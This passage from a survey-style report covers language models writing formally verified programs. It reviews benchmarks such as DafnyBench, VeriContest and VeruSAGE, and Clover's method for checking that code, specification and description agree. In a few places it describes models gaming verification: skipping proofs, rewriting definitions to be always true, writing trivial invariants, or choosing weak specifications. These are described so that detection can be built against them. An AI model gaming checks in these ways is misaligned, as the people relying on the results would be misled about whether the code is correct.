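The models seem to have improved most at repairing failed attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 54.6 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, almost the same as the best models in 2024. But the 2024 models gained only about 14 points from further attempts, while GPT-5.5 gained 34. Part of that difference is due to AxDafny's larger budget and its notes on earlier attempts, although most of the gain came within the first five attempts.

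### Training smaller models

Large models are expensive to run, so several groups have trained smaller ones for this task. The main obstacle is a lack of training examples. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million in Python.

In November 2024, Gabriel Poesia, Chloe Loughridge and Nada Amin published dafny-annotator, a tool that adds annotations to a method until Dafny accepts it. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that had not yet been trained for this task, it succeeded on 15.7 percent of a set of DafnyBench methods. To address the shortage of training examples, they had language models generate ideas for programs, write them in Dafny and extend them in small steps, using Dafny to check the results. Training on these synthetic programs together with part of DafnyBench raised the success rate to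 50.6 percent, higher than training on either alone.

*ATLAS* (2025) trained on synthetic verified programs at a larger scale. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.8 percent of DafnyBench on the first attempt, compared with 32.4 percent within ten attempts before it.

Banerjee and colleagues instead collected the attempts that larger models had made inside DafnyPro. They paired each failed attempt with a correct solution and translated Dafny's error messages into plain explanations, which gave about 31,000 examples. They then trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them inside DafnyPro on 197 programs held out of training. With five attempts per program, the smaller model solved 68 percent and the larger 70 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the two-point difference doesn't establish which model is better. Neither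 figure is directly comparable with DafnyPro's 86 percent, which was measured on the whole benchmark with ten attempts per program.

The 70 percent figure combines results from two versions of the larger model. The version trained only on correct solutions did better on the first attempt, while the version also trained on explained errors did better after five. Banerjee and colleagues therefore used the former for the first three attempts and the latter for the last two.

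Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate correct proofs, its success rate fell from 67.4 to 60.9 percent. They explain that a finished proof shows what the result should look like but not what to try when an attempt is failing. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in the repair loop and is rewarded for good results, raised the rate to 76.7 percent.

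The reward gave partial credit for the share of proof obligations that an attempt met. It also included hidden tests of whether the model's annotations implied those in the original proof. An invariant of "true", for example, is always provable but gets no credit under this scheme. For annotation, this reward worked only slightly better than a reward for success alone, which reached 75.2 percent. The trained model was still well behind Claude Opus 4.7.

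### Larger programs under human supervision

DafnyBench shows little about programs that need hundreds of lemmas. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering studied such programs in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026), using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 algorithms, most of them about graphs. The finished files contain about 74,500 lines of Dafny and 2,371 lemmas, and Dafny checks them all in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

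This task is broader than annotation because it starts from an algorithm published as pseudocode. The model rewrites the pseudocode in a standard form and drafts a contract. A person reviews both and locks the contract, along with every definition it uses, since changing a definition could weaken the contract without altering its text. A tool generates the Dafny program and a matching Python version, which is run on random tests to check that its results satisfy the contract. The remaining work is much like annotation. The model writes invariants and lemmas around a fixed program, while tools check that it has not changed the code or added unproved assumptions.

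Before attempting a proof, the model tests its invariants on the Python version. Random runs reveal false invariants. A further test looks for invariants that are true but too weak. It takes the variables' values from a real run, changes them in a way the invariants still allow, and runs the loop body once. If the invariants no longer hold, Dafny would reject them, even if no real run ever reaches those values. The earlier method for adding the numbers from 1 to *n* had a similar weakness without its invariant about `sum`. These tests cannot prove anything, but they help to explain failures. In seven cases where a proof still failed after the model had tried every way of making it easier for the solver, the tests showed that the statement was false.

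In many other cases the mathematics was right, but the solver had too many facts to process at once. The worst example was the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which compilers use to find the points that every route to a given part of a program must pass through. In its main method, 36 proofs timed out. The solution was to hide most definitions from the solver and have separate lemmas supply only the facts each step needed. This removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by a factor of about 15. Proofs that passed individually could also fail when Dafny checked the complete file, so the workflow requires the whole file to pass.

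Nineteen of the 37 algorithms took no more than a day to go from the first version of the pseudocode to a complete proof. Ten took more than a month, including long periods when work had stalled. Several of these moved forward again only after the team added tools to measure where solver effort was going. The hardest algorithm the team verified was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points. It took two weeks and 9,731 lines, and Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. The only algorithm they attempted but did not finish was a related one that splits a graph into its triconnected parts.

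People supervised the model less as the workflow improved. At first, they suggested proof techniques and changes of strategy, but later they mostly monitored progress. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which finds the largest set of edges in a graph such that no two share an endpoint, they only chose the problem and watched. The model developed both the contracts and the proof, drawing on an existing proof in Isabelle. Wesselink and colleagues acknowledge that an unnoticed mistake in the contract could undermine the entire verification.

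The study had no comparison group of people working without a model. The algorithms are also well known and were probably in the models' training data, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary company's code. Wesselink and colleagues list existing software as a subject for future work.

### Other languages

Few safety-critical systems use Dafny. SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own verifier, is more common in fields such as aviation and rail. Marmaragan, a tool that Marcos Cramer and Lucian McIntyre presented in 2025, adds annotations to existing SPARK programs. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 50.7 percent of cases on a small benchmark made by removing selected annotations from working programs.

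Merlijn Sevenhuijsen, Khashayar Etemadi and Mattias Nyberg introduced VeCoGen, a tool for C, in 2024. It also uses a repair loop, but the model writes the program itself from a formal contract, a plain-language description and some test cases. VeCoGen solved 13 of 15 programming-contest problems. Both tools are early work, tested with older models on very few programs, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do in these languages.

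Ma and colleagues provide newer results for Python and Rust. One of their benchmarks uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, and has 257 annotation tasks based on real changes to widely used Python projects. The tasks use short Python models of the required behaviour rather than the projects' own code, but their specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. The 35-billion-parameter model solved 3.1 percent of a held-out set before training on this benchmark and 68.8 percent afterwards. A version trained only on Dafny annotated 13.1 percent of a set of small Rust programs, up from 9.5 percent before training.

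## Experiments on producing verified programs from specifications

The annotation experiments began with finished code and a finished contract. For new software someone has to write both, and researchers have tested how much of that work language models can do as well. Their experiments use three versions of the task:

| Version | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof only | Specification and code | Annotations or proof |
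| Vericoding | Specification | Code and proof |
| End to end | Description in ordinary language | Specification, code and proof |

Vericoding succeeds when a model writes a new program that provably meets a specification the model did not choose. People can then check the specification instead of the code.

The end-to-end version of the task covers the most work, but verifier acceptance alone is the weakest evidence of correctness there because the model also chooses what to prove. A model asked for a sorting program could specify only that the output is as long as the input, then prove that returning the input unchanged meets this specification. An end-to-end success is stronger evidence when someone else has checked the specification.

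### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues coined the word "vericoding" for generating verified programs from formal specifications, and published the largest benchmark for it in September 2025. They collected problems from verification benchmarks (including DafnyBench), sets of ordinary programming exercises, and the documentation of numerical libraries such as NumPy. They deleted any existing code and proofs, and automatically translated problems that had only a description into formal specifications. They also used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications (7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus), of which about 10,900 compiled and passed quality checks.

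One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits. With the names changed and the two cases of `value` reordered, the main part of the Verus version is:

```
spec fn value(digits: Seq<i8>) -> int
  decreases digits.len()
{
  if digits.len() > 0 {
    2 * value(digits.subrange(1, digits.len() as int)) + digits[0]
  } else { 0 }
}

fn add(v1: &Vec<i8>, v2: &Vec<i8>) -> (result: Vec<i8>)
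  requires binary(v1@) && binary(v2@)
  ensures binary(result@),
          value(result@) == value(v1@) + value(v2@)
```

The condition `binary` requires every digit to be 0 or 1. The lowest digit comes first, so [1, 1] stands for 3 and [0, 0, 1] for 4. The model has to write the body of `add`, along with any invariants and lemmas that Verus needs.

The function `value` exists only for the proof, where whole numbers can be any size. The program has to use Rust's fixed-size numbers, so converting both lists to numbers and adding them would overflow if the lists were long. The program must instead add digit by digit and carry, and the proof must connect those carries to the unlimited numbers in the specification.

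| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The success rates usually quoted for this benchmark (82, 44 and 27 percent) are the combined rates in the last column. On most tasks, each model had five attempts. The Lean row excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8 percent.

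Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between languages, though their experiment doesn't separate the effects of each. Dafny programs can use whole numbers of any size, while in Verus the model has to handle overflow and keep two kinds of number apart. Verus is also newer, so models have had less Verus code to train on. In Lean, the model has to write out much more of the argument, and most of the Lean code it was trained on was mathematics, not programs. A person working in Lean sees what remains to be proved after every step, but these models got that feedback only five times per task.

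Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the accepted programs and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, while another 15 percent had poor translations of the original specification. The proofs for these programs were valid, but for a different task from the one intended.

No one seems to have rerun the full vericoding benchmark since. In November 2026, *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) still listed 17.9 percent as the best score on the Lean part, but that score is a poor guide to what current models can do. Li and Wang's own benchmark has 159 Rust programs, which a tool translates into Lean, with specifications written by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0 percent of the programs correct, including half of the larger ones, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 managed 3.8 percent. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan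 and colleagues, 2026) reports using Anthropic's Fable 5 to prove or disprove the statement in each of the 189 tasks in Verina, one of the sources for the vericoding benchmark. The nine models of 2025 had together solved 25.4 percent of Verina in Lean. Both of the newer experiments supplied the code, which makes them easier than vericoding, but proof was the part that had held models back.

### Verified programs that fail their tests

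Breen and colleagues tested vericoding on harder problems. Their benchmark, LCB-Pro-Dafny, consists of 250 programming-contest problems, each with a description and a Dafny specification.

The experiment used AxDafny, the same repair loop run on DafnyBench, again with up to 20 attempts. Here the model writes the code and the proof together, and Dafny's feedback sometimes includes a counterexample. A script checks that all the original contract clauses are still there and that the file has no commands for skipping proofs. A second model looks for subtler cheating, such as a definition rewritten to be always true.

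AxDafny produced verified programs for 56.4 percent of the problems: 75 percent of the easy ones, 52 percent of the medium ones and 28 percent of the hard ones. The GPT-5.5 baseline solved 11.6 percent, but it had only one attempt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from AxDafny's design and how much from trying again.

Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the contest's own tests. Only 32 of the 75 easy programs and 6 of the 52 medium ones passed. The other 89 exceeded time or memory limits, and none gave a wrong answer.

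The specifications defined the correct answer but set no limit on running time, so a model could pick a slow method that was easy to prove correct. Part of the delay also came from Dafny's compiler, whose sets and maps run more slowly than Python's built-in ones. *P³* (2026), a study of verified code generation in Lean, mentions the same problem on two other benchmarks, where agents sometimes met the specification with programs that take exponential time.

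A proof doesn't settle questions about speed and memory for a safety review unless the specification covers them. Timing can matter as much as correctness in a control system, where a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

### Why some correct programs are easier to verify

How a program is written also affects whether a proof succeeds. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, studied this with 73 short problems in Why3, a verifier that works much like Dafny. For each problem, GPT models wrote four programs, using either recursion or loops and either arrays or lists. All 292 programs passed tests before verification. Why3 verified 154 of them, with up to two rounds of repair.

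All four versions verified for 24 problems, none verified for another 24, and only some verified for the remaining 25. Recursive programs verified more often (84 of 146) than loops (70 of 146). Many of the specifications were also recursive, so the proof could follow the structure of the program, while a loop still needed an invariant.

One of the problems gives two lists of numbers in non-increasing order. The task is to find the largest distance *j* − *i* such that *i* ≤ *j* and element *i* of the first list is no greater than element *j* of the second. A program that tried every pair would be fairly easy to verify, because it would follow the definition directly. The usual fast program scans the lists once and skips most pairs, so its invariants must also establish that no skipped pair could give a better answer. This helps explain why Breen and colleagues got so many slow programs.

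Of the 138 programs that did not verify, 62 had only one goal left to prove. Yu and Martins completed one of these proofs by hand, adding lemmas without changing the code or the specification.

A team could ask for several versions of a program and keep whichever one verifies, but the gain here was modest. At least one version verified for 49 problems, compared with 44 for the best single style, recursion on arrays. Yu and Martins report one run per version, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also didn't prove that the contracts for arrays and lists were equivalent.

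### Starting from a description

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested the whole job. Their benchmark has 1,006 contest problems, each with a Verus specification that experts reviewed, a Rust solution that the contest site accepted, and a proof. They tested each part of the job separately and then all of it together, with one attempt per problem:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
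|---|---|---|
| Code from a description | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Specification from a description | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| Proof for given code and specification | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| End to end | 6.8% | 3.6% |

An end-to-end success requires that the model's specification agree with the reference, that the code pass the tests within a time limit, and that Verus accept the proof. Xie and colleagues check agreement partly by running the model's specification on correct and incorrect outputs. These rules exclude the sorting trick and most of the slow programs.

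If GPT-5.5's chances of success at the three parts were independent, it would complete all three about 7.7 percent of the time (0.572 × 0.975 × 0.138), which is close to the actual rate of 6.8 percent. So the end-to-end rate was low mainly because one-shot proofs usually failed, and specifications also failed often.

Formal specifications also made coding harder. When GPT-5.5 got the specification instead of the description, its success rate at writing code fell from 97.5 to 77.4 percent. A common mistake across the models was using Verus's proof-only number types in code that had to run.

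The proof results went out of date within months. In a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate had already risen from 14.5 percent after one round of repair to 48.5 percent after ten. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the code correct for every problem in the benchmark. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier. The verifier translated the code and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, all of which the model proved in about 35 hours for $1,792.

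The improvement didn't depend on switching to Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 49 within ten attempts, 18 of them on the first. The Verus reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

If proofs always succeeded, GPT-5.5's scores for code and specifications would imply an end-to-end success rate of about 56 percent. Nearly all the remaining failures would come from specifications. Newer models may also write better specifications, but Serbanuta and colleagues tested only the proof stage.

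### Proofs inside real projects

Contest problems are self-contained, but a proof in a real project can depend on hundreds of definitions in other files. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) draws 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including two operating-system projects, a memory allocator and a storage system. The model receives the code and the specification and must write the proof.

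The average task is 947 lines long, and more than half of those lines are specification. There is about one loop for every twelve tasks, so the loop invariants that dominate small benchmarks matter much less. Most of the work is finding and applying the right lemmas.

Yang and colleagues compared two designs for the agent. In the "hands-on" design, their program makes the model plan each step, then gives it specialised instructions for techniques such as induction or arithmetic on bits. The "hands-off" design is an ordinary coding agent with a short prompt, access to Verus and its library, and a tool that detects cheating. The small model o4-mini solved 41 percent of the tasks with the hands-on design and 17 percent without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the hands-off design, solving 81 percent. At best, GPT-5 solved 55 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 64 percent.

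Sonnet 4.5 proved every task in three parts of the benchmark but only 37 percent of those from Anvil Controller, which manages software on a cluster of computers. The human proofs there often relied on an invariant stronger than the property being proved, because the property alone was too weak for induction. Sonnet 4.5 often couldn't find such an invariant.

One of the operating systems, Atmosphere, was unpublished when the experiments began, so its proofs could not have been in the training data. Sonnet 4.5 still solved 83 percent of the Atmosphere tasks. It also completed 33 of 35 proofs that the developers had not finished. In five cases it flagged the statement to be proved as needing a change, and experts confirmed all five changes. According to one lemma, if you remove the first element of a list, the rest of the list doesn't contain that value. This is false for [1, 1], so the lemma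 needed the condition that the list has no duplicates.

The VeruSAGE tasks include the statements of the lemmas used in the original proof, which reveals much of the plan. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) cite a later score of 93.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, then make the tasks harder by removing those lemmas in stages. With all of them removed, their strongest agent still verified 52 of 60 sampled targets on a budget of $5 per attempt. The failures were mostly among targets with many lemmas, and by a score that gives those targets more weight, the agent could reliably solve only 35 percent of the tasks.

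Results for Lean projects are lower, but the models are also older. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 software-verification projects. Given only the definitions and lemmas relevant to each proof, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 41.0 percent. It solved 34.8 percent when given as much of the whole project as would fit in its context. Finding the relevant material was therefore only part of the difficulty. The average theorem depended, directly or indirectly, on about 38 items from elsewhere in its project, and failures became more common as the chains of definitions grew longer.

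*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extended vericoding to this scale. An agent has to write both the code and the proofs for a Lean project with many modules. The best agent fully solved 27 of 43 projects. Being free to choose the code sometimes helped, because the agent could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. But in harder projects, changing the code in one module often broke proofs in another. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers of the benchmark had missed.

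### What the benchmarks leave out

These success rates measure how often a model finds a proof, but a reviewer would want to know how often an accepted program does what people wanted. The few checks of this kind have produced different results. Bursuc and colleagues found weak specifications in about 9 percent of the successes they inspected, whereas Yu and Martins, who used a model to screen their contracts, confirmed only one that was seriously too weak.

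The programs are also mostly short, and researchers chose them partly because they suited the tools. The median VeriContest solution has 33 lines. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed floating-point arithmetic or complex data structures, and dropped any they couldn't verify after about 40 minutes of work. Li and Wang include numerical programs but replace floating-point numbers with exact ones, so their proofs don't cover rounding errors, which can matter a great deal in control software.

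Most of the benchmarks supply a specification that someone has already written and checked, but companies usually have to start without one. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their VeriContest result will carry over to customers' code, where the specifications are new.

Many of the problems and solutions were public before the models were trained. Translating a problem into another language removes the exact answer, but a model may still reproduce the algorithm or a useful invariant from its training data. Ganguly and colleagues try to avoid this overlap by generating new specifications for newly written Rust programs. Their system had settled every task in Verina, but given 30 minutes per statement, it proved only 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 new ones. The source problems were still public, however. Some of the generated statements were also deliberately false,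 so even a perfect prover would score below 100 percent.

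## Clover: testing whether code, specification and description agree

A model that writes both the specification and the code can produce a valid proof for a program that doesn't do what the user asked, because ordinary verification doesn't compare the specification with the request. Benchmarks detect this with reference specifications and tests written in advance, but a developer with a new program usually has neither.

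Clover, a method Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks consistency as a substitute for checking correctness. Each program must include code, a contract and a description in ordinary language. Clover accepts the program only if each part agrees with the other two. A mistake in one part should then show up as a disagreement, unless the other parts contain the same mistake.

### The six checks

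One of the six checks is ordinary verification with Dafny. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one part from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 rebuilds | How Clover compares the result with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Code | Same outputs on five test inputs |
| Description | Code | Same outputs on five test inputs |
| Description | Contract | Dafny proves the two contracts equivalent |
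| Contract | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the two texts match |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the two texts match |

The check that rebuilds code from the contract is meant to expose weak contracts. If a sorting contract specifies only the length of the output, GPT-4 should have no basis for generating code that sorts. Clover also gives each method a meaningless name, because Sun and colleagues found that a descriptive name could reveal the method's purpose even when the contract or description was incomplete. Clover treats loop invariants as part of the code, since they make no sense without it.

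To compare contracts, Clover writes the equivalence as a pair of Dafny lemmas, one for the preconditions and one for the postconditions. For the array-maximum method, the second is roughly:

```
lemma SamePostconditions(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures OriginalPost(a, m) <==> RebuiltPost(a, m)
{ }
```

The body is empty, so Dafny has to find the proof unaided. If it succeeds, the postconditions are equivalent, but they may also be equivalent if it fails. In one case, both versions stated that a value occurs exactly once in an array, but Dafny could not prove them equivalent.

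The comparisons of code are weaker. The five test arrays for the maximum method are [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [−1, −2, −3, −4, −5], [0, 0, 0], [5, 10] and [99]. A method that returned the larger of the first and last elements would pass all five.

Clover relies entirely on GPT-4 to compare descriptions. GPT-4 writes up to three new descriptions, and a separate call, without the first call's context, judges whether any of them matches the original. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 detected contradictions but often missed information that one text added or left out. Omissions matter a great deal because a weak specification usually leaves something out.

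### The 2023 experiment

Sun and colleagues wrote CloverBench, a set of 60 textbook programs in Dafny, and made four faulty versions of each program. For a method that swaps two integers, the description in one version might ask only for one value to be copied to the other. A second version has a contract that is too weak, and a third keeps the original code but weakens both the contract and the description too much. In the fourth, the code and contract agree with each other but not with the description, as when the method returns its inputs unswapped. Dafny accepts all 240 faulty versions, so verification alone would have a false acceptance rate of 100 percent.

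Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one try, and 52 when each had ten and needed only one success. It accepted none of the faulty versions in either case. The individual checks were far less reliable, as the number of programs each accepted out of 60 shows:

| Check | Correct programs, 1 try → 10 tries | Weak contract | Weak contract and description |
|---|---|---|---|
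| Ordinary verification | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 |
| Contract to code | 53 → 57 | 34 → 44 | 34 → 39 |
| Description to code | 49 → 56 | 49 → 56 | 29 → 42 |
| Description to contract | 51 → 53 | 0 → 0 | 16 → 30 |
| Contract to description | 60 → 60 | 36 → 47 | 36 → 56 |
| Code to description | 58 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 9 → 17 |
| All six | 45 → 52 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The contract-to-code check, designed to catch weak contracts, accepted 44 of the 60 with ten tries, apparently because GPT-4 could guess a textbook program's purpose from an incomplete contract. The description-to-contract check rejected all 60, because GPT-4 rebuilt a contract from the correct description and Dafny could not prove it equivalent to the weak one. This check also rejected every program whose code and contract both contradicted the description.

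The model matters as well. With CodeLlama in place of GPT-4, Clover accepted only two of the 60 correct programs.

### What zero false acceptances in 240 means

If the 240 faulty versions were independent random draws from the faults that occur in practice, zero acceptances would put the false acceptance rate below about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 240 rejections in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.988²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05).

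The 240 versions come from only 60 programs, though, so they are not independent. A checker that handles one version of a program well will probably handle the others well too. If each program counts as one observation, the bound rises to 4.9 percent. Sun and colleagues also chose the faults themselves, aiming for ones that would be hard to reject. This may make the test harder than ordinary use, but the faults may not resemble the ones a model makes.

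Clover rejected the correct versions of eight programs even with ten tries, so its rejections of the 32 faulty versions of those programs are also weak evidence that it can detect faults. It might have rejected them for the same unrelated reasons, such as GPT-4's trouble with Dafny's syntax.

Even when the false acceptance rate is low, the share of accepted programs that are faulty depends on how many of the submitted programs are faulty. Suppose Clover accepts 87 percent of correct programs and 1.2 percent of faulty ones. If half the programs a model submits are faulty, about 1.4 percent of the accepted ones will be too, rising to about 11 percent if nine in ten are faulty.

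### The cost of repeated tries

Allowing more tries makes a check less likely to reject a correct program but more likely to accept a faulty one. The second effect is clearest among the 60 programs whose contract and description are both too weak, where the description-to-contract check accepted 16 with one try and 30 with ten. If the six checks failed independently, their acceptance rates would predict 0.4 false acceptances among these programs with one try and 3.6 with ten. There were none, which suggests that the checks tended to miss different programs.

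However, the detailed results show that with ten tries, 28 of these 60 programs failed only one check and would have been accepted without it. For 16 programs, that check was code-to-description, which relies on GPT-4's judgement. For ten, it was description-to-contract, which also rejected the correct versions of three of those ten programs.

### Programs from elsewhere

Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Seventeen were out of scope because 15 needed auxiliary functions, which Clover could not handle, and two had descriptions that allowed more than one output. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33, all of them correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine turned out to be faulty, although people had written them and Dafny had verified them.

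Four of the six had preconditions that contradicted the description, for instance by forbidding empty arrays that the description allowed. The other two had postconditions that were too weak. (The paper's summary gives the split as five and one.) One of the two weak postconditions belonged to a method for checking whether a number *n* is a perfect square. For a no answer, it required only that no square smaller than *n* be equal to *n*, which is true of every number. The other method was meant to report whether one sequence occurs inside another, but the last line of its code set the result to false, so it always returned false. Dafny accepted it because the postcondition had `true` where it should have had `result`, and so placed no condition on the answer.

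This run is better evidence of practical value than the 240 designed faults, because nobody had planted the mistakes it found. They are also the kind of disagreement between documents that a checklist reviewer would look for. But the run covers only 33 short programs.

In a smaller trial that used Verus instead of Dafny, Clover accepted 32 of 41 correct programs with one try and 36 with ten. The trial included no faulty versions, so it gives no evidence about false acceptance.

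### A theory of reconstruction

Sun and colleagues model a single reconstruction check mathematically. In the check from description to contract, for example, the language model defines a probability distribution over contracts for a given description. The analysis groups contracts that mean the same thing, even if their wording differs, and assumes that one meaning is more likely than any other. The check draws one contract from the distribution and accepts if it is equivalent to the contract under test.

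Five quantities determine how well this works:

- *c*₁ is the chance that a contract that is consistent with its description is the favourite reading.
- *c*₀ is the chance that an inconsistent contract is the favourite reading.
- *l* is a lower limit on how often the model produces its favourite reading.
- *u* is an upper limit on how often it produces any other particular reading.
- *p* is the chance that these limits hold for a given case.

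The theorem gives two bounds:

```
P(accept, if consistent)    >=  l · p · c1
P(accept, if inconsistent)  <=  c0 + (1 - c0) · (p · u + 1 - p)
```

Suppose *l* is 0.3, *p* is 0.99, *c*₁ is 0.95, and *c*₀ and *u* are both 0.01. One try then accepts at least 28 percent of consistent pairs and at most 3 percent of inconsistent ones. With ten independent tries, the bounds become 91 and 11 percent. More tries therefore widen the gap at first, but they also keep increasing the share of inconsistent pairs accepted.

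The theorem covers only one check and assumes a perfect test of equivalence. Sun and colleagues do not extend it to all six checks, because the checks are not independent. If they were, the measured one-try acceptance rates imply that Clover would have accepted 59 percent of correct programs. It accepted 75 percent, because easy programs tended to pass every check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that *u* may not be negligible in practice.

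### Descriptions that allow several outputs

The theory assumes that each description is consistent with only one meaning, so the description must fix a single output for every input. Many good specifications allow several. For example, if GPT-4 rebuilt the seL4 scheduler from its specification, the new code could pick a different but equally valid thread, and the comparison of outputs would reject a correct program.

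A developer could avoid this by specifying every choice, but the contract would then forbid harmless changes to the code. The original version of Clover therefore suits small functions with one right answer better than components where the developer deliberately leaves choices open.

### Errors that generator and checker share

The theory is useful only if *c*₀ is small. This term measures how often a wrong contract is exactly what the model would rebuild, which should be rare for faults that people introduce by hand. But suppose the same model wrote the contract from the description. If it misreads the description in the same way 80 percent of the time, each try has an 80 percent chance of repeating the misreading and accepting the error. When *c*₀ is 0.5, the bound on false acceptance is at least 50 percent, regardless of the number of tries.

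Sun and colleagues recognised that Clover cannot detect an edge case that all three parts miss, though they expected this to be rare and had not seen it happen. In one test on GPT-4's own mistakes, GPT-4 wrote code and a contract from each of the 60 descriptions, 20 times over. By the counts for each program, 548 of the 1,200 outputs were correct. Clover accepted 490 of these and none of the 652 incorrect ones. This is encouraging, but many of the faulty outputs probably failed ordinary verification, and the descriptions were precise accounts of familiar exercises.

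Results are worse on harder tasks. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had small current models write formal specifications for programming exercises. In one exercise, the task was to find the largest position at which an array element is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Only five of one model's 30 specifications were correct. Eight others made the same mistake of allowing the answer −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote among the 30 would have chosen the wrong specification.

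On HumanEval+, a standard set of Python problems, two wrong specifications from the same model were equivalent about 25 percent of the time. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the rate was 10 percent. Dai and colleagues also tested a round trip, in which a model translates a specification into ordinary language and back, and a solver compares the two formal versions. This test accepted specifications for 64.6 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks, but the model had written a correct one for only 39.2 percent, so on at least a quarter of the tasks every specification the test accepted was wrong. The round trip is simpler than Clover because it doesn't check code, but it depends on the same assumption about *c*₀.

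Using a different model as the checker should help, but only partly. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share errors with one another, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Better generators may not solve the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that strong models make fewer obvious slips, and that their wrong answers are more coherent and harder for a checker to reject. None of these studies tested Clover, but all are relevant to its central assumption.

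### Blind and direct comparison

Clover's rebuilding steps would be unnecessary if a model could read the description and the contract and judge whether they agree. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, compared the two approaches using Clover's own Dafny programs. They point out that every correct program in the original scoring was unedited, so a checker that only detected edits could have scored perfectly. To prevent this, they added 118 contracts rewritten without changing the meaning, and used Dafny to prove each one equivalent to its original.

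In claimcheck, one model describes the contract without seeing the request, and a second model compares that description with the request. One contract was for a method that removes the first element of an array, but its postcondition required the method to keep everything except the last element. The first model accurately described the contract as removing the last element, and the second model spotted the mismatch.

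Amster and colleagues score each method by averaging the share of faithful contracts it accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. On the Dafny programs, claimcheck scored 93.1 percent, and the same model judging directly scored 84.0. Much of that gap came from better instructions, since the direct judge scored 88.9 when it also had claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common faults. Claimcheck's score fell to 90.1 when the first model could see the request, mainly because claimcheck then missed more faults.

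The advantage disappeared with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6 percent by direct judgement with the list, and 95.3 percent with a version of claimcheck that also showed it the contract. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on mathematical statements in Lean, in which direct judgement clearly beat the round trip. Blind reconstruction may therefore mainly help weaker models.

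Claimcheck missed 5.5 percent of the faulty pairs, or about ten of 182. Clover missed none on similar material, but it ran six checks and rejected more correct programs. The comparison also leaves out the 60 cases in which the contract and description were both too weak. In such cases the two may agree, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. Clover could reject these cases only because the code still did more than either text described.

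### Replacing the model's judgement

Other methods are designed to rely less on a model's judgment of whether two texts match. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adapts Clover's idea by checking clause by clause whether each text covers the other. This addresses the omissions that GPT-4 tended to overlook.

Clark Barrett, one of Clover's creators, later worked on a version that uses an SMT solver for the final comparison. A model formalises a rule, translates the result back into English and formalises it again, and the solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas were initially equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending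 on the model and the area of law. When a model could diagnose and repair the faulty step, this rose to 79 to 95 percent.

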